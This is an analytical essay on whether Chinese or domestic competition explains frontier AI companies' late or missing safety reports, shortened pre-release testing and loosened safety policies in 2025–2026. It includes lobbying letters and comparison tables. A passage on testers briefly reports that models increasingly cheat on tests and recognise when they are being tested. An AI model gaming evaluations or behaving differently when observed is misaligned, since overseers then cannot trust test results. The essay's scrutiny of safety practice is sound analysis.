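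The dispute over Google's promises lasted into the summer. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the British lawmakers' letter, accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. Its accusation is stronger on the promise to explain how governments take part in testing, because Google had not answered reporters' direct questions about the British institute. Google answered those questions in August, when it also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It maintained that it was keeping all its commitments. Google had a fair defence on the timing of the report, since the Seoul text, like the White House one, sets no deadline.

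According to Nolan, the lawmakers asked Google to commit to a timetable for safety reports on all future models, to name the outside testers, and to say when each had done its tests. An outsider could have used those dates to work out whether the launch came before testing ended.

DeepSeek put an improved version of its V3 model online on 24 March and announced it the next day, when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's release is unlikely to have hurried Google, because Google's report came 22 days after the launch. If DeepSeek had caused Google to launch a day or two early, the report would have been only a day or two late. Either Google had planned to launch without a report, or the report was still weeks from completion when DeepSeek's model appeared. Likewise, ChatGPT's image generator might explain why Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users on 29 March, but not why no report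 was ready on 25 March.

Google had also released experimental models without a card before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety reports, lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out on 5 February, and notes that the model was only ever released as experimental. The practice appears to predate R1's release on 20 January. Google had offered an experimental version of a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in December 2024, and the index dates that model's card 15 April 2025, though this could be the date of an update. The missing report in March therefore looks like the result of an existing practice, which Google now applied to what many considered the best model in the world.

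The experimental label Google used lets a company release a model to users before the paperwork is complete, which is useful against any competitor. Transformer cited a Wired article reporting that Google had a record of rushed product testing and that several reviewers had quit because they felt the company had not fully addressed their concerns. If that is accurate, Google rushed habitually, and the cause must have lasted longer than a single launch in one week.

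### Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April and published a model card that Kahn and Nolan found similar in length and detail to Google's six-page one. AI safety experts criticised both. Nolan and Kahn's earlier article mentions the criticism of Llama 4 but includes no reply from Meta. By the standard of its previous generation, Meta had relaxed its reporting. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, it had published a 92-page paper that covered safety tests as well as training.

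DeepSeek threatened Meta more directly than it threatened the other large American developers. Meta and DeepSeek both let anyone download their models, so a business using Llama could replace it with R1 and run it on the same computers. Axios reported in January that DeepSeek's announcement had alarmed Meta. Of the four lapses, Llama 4 therefore fits the market route best.

It is only one case, though, and Meta had time to do better. Llama 4 came out 75 days after R1, and a thorough report on completed tests takes days or a few weeks to write, so a hurry to launch doesn't easily explain Meta's thin one. Meta may have done fewer tests or decided to publish less about them. DeepSeek's success could have contributed to either decision, but so could a general loss of interest in safety reporting after the change of government in Washington.

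OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and declined to publish a safety report for it, saying it was "not a frontier model", Kahn and Nolan reported. OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, but the company advertised GPT-4.1 as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o, its main model for ordinary use. On its launch page, OpenAI reported that paid graders had preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 in 80% of comparisons. OpenAI had found certain risks in GPT-4o, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether the stronger GPT-4.1's risks were also below that level.

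According to the Wikipedia article *GPT-4.1*, two teams later independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more inclined to behave in ways its developer did not intend. The researcher Owain Evans led one team, and the other was at SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses.

Haste is a poor explanation for OpenAI's failure to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. A company in a hurry would publish the report late, but OpenAI decided not to publish one at all. Two days after GPT-4.1, it released o3 and o4-mini with a full system card. These were its best models and the ones it needed most to compete with Google, so a shortage of time should have affected their report first.

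OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the White House commitments, since GPT-4.1 was not the most powerful model available. But the G7 code has no exception for less powerful models, and OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 to developers as a major release.

In three of the four cases, the company put the release into a category it treated as exempt. Deep research was classed as limited, Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and GPT-4.1 as not a frontier model. None of these categories has anything to do with China or a particular American rival. Competition may have made companies more eager to use the exemptions, but they could do so only because the promises were vague and nobody enforced them.

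### Lapses and punctual reports compared

The table sets the four lapses beside seven launches whose reports came out the same day. It covers OpenAI's most prominent launches from January to August 2025, along with one model each from Google, Meta and Anthropic. The rival launches are the main models from five American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek and Alibaba). The table includes previews but leaves out smaller models, such as Google's Flash line. Qwen and QwQ are Alibaba's models. Grok 4, for which xAI had published no safety report by late August, appears only as a rival launch.

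| Model | Launch in 2025 | Days until the report | Nearest American rival launch | Nearest Chinese launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January | 0 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 13 days after | DeepSeek R1, 3 days before |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 31 January | 0 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 days after | Qwen2.5-Max, 2 days before |
| **Deep research (OpenAI)** | 2 February | 23 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 3 days after | Qwen2.5-Max, 4 days before |
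| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February | 0 | GPT-4.5, 3 days after | QwQ-Max preview, 1 day after |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February | 0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 days before | QwQ-Max preview, 2 days before |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google)** | 25 March | 22 | Llama 4, 11 days after | DeepSeek V3 update, 1 day before |
| **Llama 4 (Meta)** | 5 April | 0, but thin | GPT-4.1, 9 days after | DeepSeek V3 update, 12 days before |
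| **GPT-4.1 (OpenAI)** | 14 April | No report | Llama 4, 9 days before | Qwen3, 15 days after |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April | 0 | Llama 4, 11 days before | Qwen3, 13 days after |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July | 0 | Grok 4, 8 days before | Qwen3 update, 4 days after |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August | 0 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 days before | Qwen3 update, 13 days before |

TIME counts 22 days for deep research, but OpenAI's own dates, 2 and 25 February, are 23 days apart.

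The lapses do not cluster around launches by either kind of rival. One of the four lapses came within a week of an American rival's launch, compared with four of the seven punctual reports. Two of the four came within a week of a Chinese launch, compared with five of the seven. If anything, companies reported more punctually when a rival launched something at about the same time, but eleven launches are far too few to generalize from, and eight of them were OpenAI's. Still, anyone who cites how close DeepSeek's V3 update came to Gemini 2.5 Pro should also explain why Anthropic published its report on time a day before an Alibaba launch, and why OpenAI did so three days after R1.

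The table also depends on what counts as a launch. ChatGPT's image generator came out on the same day as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the table leaves it out because it was a new feature of an existing model. If it counted, Gemini's distance from the nearest American launch would fall from 11 days to 0, and the lapse would look like a clear case of domestic rivalry. Adding more Chinese developers would also shorten the distances in the last column. A writer who already favours one explanation can therefore choose a list of launches to fit it.

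A rival's launch can also matter before it happens, because companies hear rumours about each other's plans and may hurry to be first. The table therefore counts launches both before and after each date. It cannot include launches that a company feared but that never took place or came much later than expected.

### How often launches coincide by chance

A simple calculation shows how little a close date proves. Suppose rivals launch *n* models a year, on random dates. The period from seven days before a given date to seven days after it lasts 15 days, so on average it contains *n* × 15/365 launches. The chance that it contains at least one is

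1 − exp(−*n* × 15/365)

With 12 launches a year, the chance is 39%. With four, it is 15%.

The real numbers are higher. Counted by the same rules as the table, Google's American rivals made 19 main launches in 2025: ten by OpenAI, five by Anthropic, three by xAI and one by Meta. A random date therefore had a 54% chance of falling within a week of at least one of them. OpenAI's American rivals made 13, which gives a 41% chance. DeepSeek and Alibaba made about six each, so a random date had a 39% chance of falling within a week of a Chinese launch.

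At that rate, the chance that at least two of four lapses would fall within a week of a Chinese launch is about 51%, if the dates are independent of each other. Two of the four did, which is what one would expect if Chinese launches had no effect on the lapses.

The V3 update came only a day before Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more unusual. A random date has about a 9% chance of falling within a day of one of the 12 Chinese launches. But with 11 launches to choose from, there is about a 66% chance that at least one would fall that close to a Chinese launch, and someone looking for a pattern would naturally pick it out.

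Launch dates are not random. Companies avoid the end of December and favour the weeks around their own conferences, and launches often come close together. In February, March and April 2025, 60 of the 89 days were within a week of a main launch by one of Google's American rivals. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of the other 29 days, in the longest quiet period of the three months.

Planned launch dates would be better evidence than actual ones. Altman's post of 17 January gave OpenAI's plan for o3-mini before R1 came out, so readers can compare it with the actual launch date to check whether R1 brought the launch forward. The companies have published no such plans for deep research or Gemini 2.5 Pro. An internal calendar showing the original launch date, when a manager changed it and when safety testing was due to end would be stronger evidence than more coincidences in timing.

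### Before R1 and after Gemini 3

The launch of GPT-4o helps separate the effect of domestic competition from that of Chinese competition, because few Americans had heard of DeepSeek at the time. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its safety teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was giving testers less time than before.

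OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. That delay was almost four times as long as the one for deep research. A company can therefore rush its tests and publish its report months late even when no Chinese competitor worries it. The comparison also weakens the idea that OpenAI's reporting suddenly deteriorated in 2025, because deep research was an improvement on GPT-4o.

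DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024, seven days before GPT-4o. Judged by timing alone, China would share the blame for GPT-4o as well. But V2 made little impression in the United States, though it started a price war among Chinese AI companies, and Google's conference is a much more likely reason for OpenAI's choice of date.

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and many reviewers considered it better than OpenAI's models. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, The Wall Street Journal reported. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other work, including plans for advertising. Because he was writing to employees rather than to officials or the public, he had less reason to exaggerate the threat. The memo is some of the clearest evidence from the period that OpenAI felt threatened by an American rival.

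OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later and published a safety report the same day. The report was an update to GPT-5's system card, and an update is quicker to write than a new card. Late reports were the most visible lapses of 2025, but there was no delay here, even though intense domestic rivalry should have made one most likely. The pressure might still have shortened the tests, because a punctual report can describe rushed work.

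OpenAI had already improved by then. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for a tool that combined deep research with Operator, came out on launch day in July, and GPT-5's system card followed in August.

Google also became more punctual with its model cards. Its index gives the date each card was published or last updated, so a card with the launch date cannot have come out late. A later date doesn't show that a card was late. For example, the index dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, ten weeks after it was first published. The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower and more powerful version of that model, has its launch date of 1 August 2025, four weeks before the lawmakers' letter. The Gemini 3 Pro card also has its launch date.

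Google kept this up even when it was releasing models faster. Shao (2026) described the pace as a record in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. In the index, the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash run from 19 May to 2 September 2026, also a span of 106 days, so Google seems to have published the cards as it released the models. Flash models are smaller than Google's flagships and may need less testing, but they still need a report.

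Since January 2026, California law has required developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The law may help explain why the 2026 cards were on time, but Google and OpenAI had started publishing on launch day months before it took effect. Competition had not eased in the meantime, so the companies could evidently compete and still publish on time. Launch dates don't show whether they also gave their testers enough time.

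## Reasons given in company safety policies and by staff

OpenAI released o3 with a full system card on 16 April 2025. Five days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company was giving testers only days to examine its new models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources.

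### Days instead of months

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. Some o3 testers had less than a week, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The article describes the eight people as OpenAI staff and outside testers. It also reports that GPT-4's testers found some worrying capabilities only after two months. If so, a one-week test with the same methods would have missed them.

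The complaints also concerned the kind of tests OpenAI ran. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still have the necessary knowledge. To find out, testers can train it further on specialised material and see how dangerous it becomes. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, weaker models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

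Retellings of the story differ on why OpenAI was in a hurry. The Decoder cites sources who said the company wanted to keep pace with competitors like Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* lists the same three companies without attributing the list to anyone. TechBriefly mentions none of them and attributes the pressure to open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. Whether the story seems to be evidence for domestic rivalry or for competition with China therefore depends on which retelling someone reads.

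The Decoder and City AM are probably closer to the original. Both name Meta and xAI but leave out Anthropic, and two writers guessing in April 2025 would be unlikely to make the same choices, so the list presumably comes from the Financial Times. TechBriefly may have added DeepSeek as a guess, which would be understandable because DeepSeek had been in the news all year and Altman had promised to bring releases forward after R1.

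Smaller details also varied between news reports. City AM described three American competitors as being in a "global AI arms race", a phrase that suggests rival countries. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI wanted to keep pace, City AM wrote that it wanted to stay ahead, and Windows Central wrote in *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* that it wanted to keep a healthy lead. These phrases have different implications because, in the race model, a company just behind the leader cuts more precautions than the leader does.

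Even an accurate list of competitors would be weak evidence of what caused the hurry. An outside tester knows when access began and when OpenAI wanted the results, but is much less likely to know why a manager chose that date. Employees may not know either. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that safety procedures were heavily siloed and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". People in that position can reliably report that a deadline got shorter, but they may be repeating their colleagues' assumptions when they explain why. People who talk to reporters are also likely to be more worried than average, although that is a poor reason to doubt what eight people say about the length of a test.

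Testers had similar complaints in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so they could not finish large tests in time. The article described American companies as racing to get models to market and did not mention China as a reason.

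Testing time fell from months to days in the first report and from weeks to days in the second, so together they do not show a steady decline. Either testers had regained some time in between, or the two outlets spoke to people with different kinds of access.

Axios also describes problems that would exist even without a race. Models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Many also score so highly on the existing hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder test. To do so, he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for details of unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

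Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that the short deadlines, limited access and expensive tests all seemed to result from companies letting testers in voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, companies can easily cut the time for outside testing because they have no obligation to provide it. This fits pressure from either Chinese or American rivals, since a company in a hurry will first cut work it isn't obliged to do.

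### Faster improvement as a third explanation

OpenAI explained its faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post that introduced its revised safety framework on 15 April. The company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred it to the new framework. If this explanation is right, technical progress would have shortened the tests even if OpenAI had no competitors.

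OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of test. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and the scores indicate whether a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The second kind is slower and includes work by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outsiders. OpenAI uses it when its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, wants more evidence, and periodically to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

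The explanation is somewhat convincing. If OpenAI had tested each of its ten main launches in 2025 for six months, it would have had about five models in testing at any time. Some studies also take too long to be useful. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had supported a laboratory trial to measure biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

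Faster improvement made it possible for OpenAI to release models so often, but competition better explains why it chose to. Without competitors, a company that can improve its models every few weeks could combine several months of improvements in one release and test that release thoroughly. Doing so would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because the leading AI model would have changed three or four times during six months of testing.

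The explanation is least convincing for o3 itself. Six months of testing might be excessive for a small update, but o3 was one of OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI gives it in the framework as an example of a frontier model that needs testing. (It had denied that status to GPT-4.1 the day before.)

Rapid progress does not always lead a company to test faster. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, or until its models had grown by a set amount. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had found that the three-month deadline made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

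Chinese developers are about seven months behind American ones, so fear of China is a better reason to avoid six months of testing than to give testers less than a week.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in the same April 2025 revision. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards for a kind of risk if another frontier developer builds or releases a model that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical danger level for that risk without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

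The clause does not mention any country, so a careless release by Meta could trigger it as easily as one by DeepSeek. OpenAI argues that its own safeguards prevent less harm once another company has made a dangerous capability available, so a competitor that took half of OpenAI's customers with a safe product would not trigger the clause.

The most likely trigger is an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. In April 2025, Meta and DeepSeek were both releasing such models. By 2026 the best ones were Chinese, so a Chinese company is more likely to prompt OpenAI to use the clause now than when the clause was written. Even then, the stated concern would be criminal misuse of the Chinese model rather than a fear that America would lose the race.

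The promise to stay more protective than the other developer offers limited protection, because one careless developer could lower the standard for every company that makes it. Suppose five companies had the same clause and a sixth released a dangerous model with no safeguards. The five could then meet this condition with almost any safeguard. They would still have to judge that loosening their own rules adds little to the overall risk, but that is easier to argue once the dangerous model is available to everyone.

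OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and its own rules would have required it to announce doing so. Competitors can also affect its decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to that judgment, although it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

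By late 2026, OpenAI was tightening its rules. In August it was rewriting its voluntary Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and in November it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow down releases. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with Californian and European law. This framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, with no exception for what a competitor has done. That rule would still apply if OpenAI used the competitor clause in its voluntary framework.

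The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks covered by OpenAI's framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI did not link this change to competitors. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it would address persuasion through its usage rules instead. The change can be explained without competition with China or with domestic rivals.

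### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of safeguards that became stricter for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models become too capable for the safeguards in place. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

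In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic replaced this 2023 exception, which concerned a hostile state, with a much broader one. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It promised that, if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025.

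Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to competitors for loosening the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level, which it considered unnecessarily complex. In May it narrowed its main security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state. It argued that harm was more likely to come from users who got around a model's safeguards than from people who stole the model. Fear of China would probably have led it to strengthen protection against foreign spies. Anthropic began applying the standard to its models that month, so the change may also have made a launch easier.

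Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For example, it recommends that a developer whose AI could replace a top research team be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work, test its models and safeguards more systematically, and publish a risk report that an outside expert has reviewed.

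Anthropic gave three reasons for the new approach. The first was that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic quoted a report by the think tank RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

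None of these reasons identifies a competitor. Unclear test results would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. The political climate supports the policy route only if fear of China helped to create it. Government hackers are so capable that companies cannot meet the security requirement, whatever other AI companies do. China could be relevant here as a potential thief, but that would be a reason for more security.

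Competitors are more prominent in the policy itself. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The same sentence appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. In February, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had been able to introduce its existing safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost.

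The company therefore loosened its policy because of competition it expected. Expected competition can still be a genuine cause, but it is harder to check. It need not produce evidence such as lost customers or hurried launches, and a company that wants looser rules can always predict that it will need them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in remarks to TIME, quoted by PC Gamer. He said that with AI advancing so rapidly, it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is fairly good evidence that competition mattered, because the admission was awkward for a company known for its caution, and Kaplan could have mentioned China if he had only wanted a reason that sounded good. However, blaming the carelessness of others is also convenient.

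Kaplan gave two reasons in one sentence, fast progress and competition, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted only the words about competitors.

Kaplan did not name the competitors in the quoted remark, and neither does the policy. Journalists supplied the names. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* mentions OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as smaller Chinese developers with cheaper models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* mentions only the three American companies. As with the Financial Times story, the evidence about whether the rivals were Chinese or domestic comes partly from the people retelling the events.

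Both articles also mention a dispute with the Pentagon. On the day the new policy came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. The dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, however, and neither article gives evidence that it influenced the safety policy.

### Who counts as a competitor

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. This gives Anthropic more freedom than press reports suggested. City AM and The Indian Express reported that the company would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Under the actual text,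 the promise lapses if Anthropic cannot be confident that its competitors are far behind, even if none of them has released such a model.

Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own models until it has done so, if there is strong evidence that every developer that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

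The appendix's terms depend on how capable a competitor's models are and, for the promise to match precautions, on how careful the competitor is. They do not mention any country. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, so it evidently had foreign developers in mind as well as American ones.

China affects the two promises differently. In June 2026 Anthropic was almost level with OpenAI, so it could not have claimed a clear lead even if there had been no Chinese AI companies. Chinese developers would have mattered more to the promise to match precautions, because a single careless competitor cancels it. Even if a new law made every American developer careful, one careless Chinese company could still release Anthropic from that promise, as long as being seven months behind counts as "soon", which Anthropic does not define.

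The table compares OpenAI's clause with Anthropic's promises.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a competitor | Any frontier developer whose model reaches the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards | Any developer that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model |
| What may change | The safeguards OpenAI requires for that kind of risk | Whether Anthropic has to delay development and release |
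| What stays in place | Safeguards stricter than the other developer's | Anthropic's plans for itself, which it expects to carry out whatever others do |
| Who must be told | The public | The public, in a risk report with some redactions; the board and an oversight trust must approve the report if a comparison with competitors is a major part of the case |

OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor is careless before it can loosen its safeguards, so it keeps them in place when it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and may otherwise continue. A developer that hides its work is therefore more likely to weaken precautions at Anthropic than at OpenAI, whether that developer is in China or the United States.

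Google DeepMind and Meta took other developers into account in their frameworks of February 2025, also without singling out China. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not reach the threshold, so Meta could loosen its safeguards without a separate clause allowing it. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

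These documents set out what a company may do, which can differ from what it does. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover, a change it describes as mostly a clarification. In July it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in such situations. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models that November.

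Future risk reports could provide better evidence about which competitors matter. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to compare its models and precautions with those of relevant competitors if it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and defends its own models partly by comparing them with others. It must also describe how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version. In July it decided to guarantee the complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, so fewer employees will know what the redacted parts contain.

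## Where companies invoked China and what government changed

OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 names no country, but a letter the company sent to the White House a month earlier mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. President Trump had ordered a new national plan for AI, and the White House science office was taking comments until 15 March. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), officials had already made clear that beating China was a major priority, and they were dismantling or rewriting Biden's safety policies. The companies therefore knew which arguments would appeal to the White House.

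### What the companies asked for

OpenAI (2025) made five requests and tied them all to China. It used its most alarming language in the copyright request, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not. It also asked for faster approval of power lines, changes to the rules on chip exports, and quicker government purchases of AI. These four requests have little to do with how carefully a company tests its models.

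The fifth request was for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. OpenAI wanted it to cover state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as an example. The California bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it the previous September, so OpenAI was asking for protection against any similar bill that followed.

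OpenAI proposed freeing companies from new laws in return for their volunteering to share their models with the federal government for testing. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered to do this under Biden.

In its letter, OpenAI argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is partly right, since California can fine OpenAI but can do little to a company in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. Whether the difference matters depends on how much a testing rule would slow OpenAI down, which the letter doesn't estimate. The letter counts 781 AI-related state bills, but only a few concern frontier safety, so the total is little help in judging how much those few would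 slow OpenAI down.

Google also asked the government to override state laws on frontier models, but did not mention China in making that request. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) names China only in a passage about patents, where the company worries that foreign holders of bad patents could block American products. Elsewhere it refers to a "global AI competition" without naming a rival. Abiri quotes that phrase beside OpenAI's warnings about the Chinese Communist Party as examples of the same rhetoric, which makes the two letters sound more alike than they are.

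In the more important part of its letter, Google urged the government to oppose disclosure requirements that would reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. It did not object to officials encouraging model cards, which it called "already an industry norm". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card twelve days after the letter.

Google also wanted each developer to answer mainly to its home government, with other countries accepting the results of that government's tests. Its stated reason was the burden of duplicate testing. Under such a system, Google would not have needed to give Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's AI Security Institute, before or after the release.

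Anthropic cited China when it asked for more oversight. Anthropic (2025) urged the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' consent, and to develop tests for national security risks. It also said that developers should eventually be required to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks. One reason it gave was that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed the ability to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic.

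OpenAI had drawn a different lesson from R1, that America's lead was small and shrinking and that state laws would shrink it further. Fear of China therefore does not always lead companies to ask for weaker rules.

The companies agreed that the government should support research on testing AI models, but disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government to keep investing in the science of testing.

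| Request | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Bearing on safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier models | Override them, because of China | Override them; China not mentioned | No request in Meyer's comparison | Direct, because these laws could require tests and reports |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works, because of China | Protect it; China not mentioned | No request in Meyer's comparison | None |
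| Power and data centres | Faster permits and public finance, because of China | Faster permits | Faster permits and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Indirect at most |
| Chip exports | Sell freely to more countries, but ban Huawei's chips | Reduce the burden on cloud companies | Tighten the limits | Indirect, because a bigger lead would leave more time for tests |
| Government testing | Voluntary, with relief from state laws in return | Voluntary, mainly by the home government | Keep the AI Safety Institute, and perhaps require tests later | Direct |

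The companies' requests about chips could in principle show which of them feared China enough to accept a loss of business. Anthropic's requests came closest to doing so, but the limits it wanted would have cost it little, because it buys chips and does not sell them. It asked for an end to sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and for a lower limit on how many chips buyers in most countries could order without a review. That limit was then 1,700 chips, or about $40 million.

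Google, which rents out computing power around the world, complained that the existing rule was too hard on cloud companies. OpenAI's proposal would have opened more countries to American AI and kept some Chinese models out of their data centres. Nvidia had the most to lose and called the controls "misguided", according to Transformer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, says the race with China brings such firms government support but closes a large market to them. Each company's position matched its business, so the chip requests do not show how much any of them feared China.

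### The Senate hearing of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

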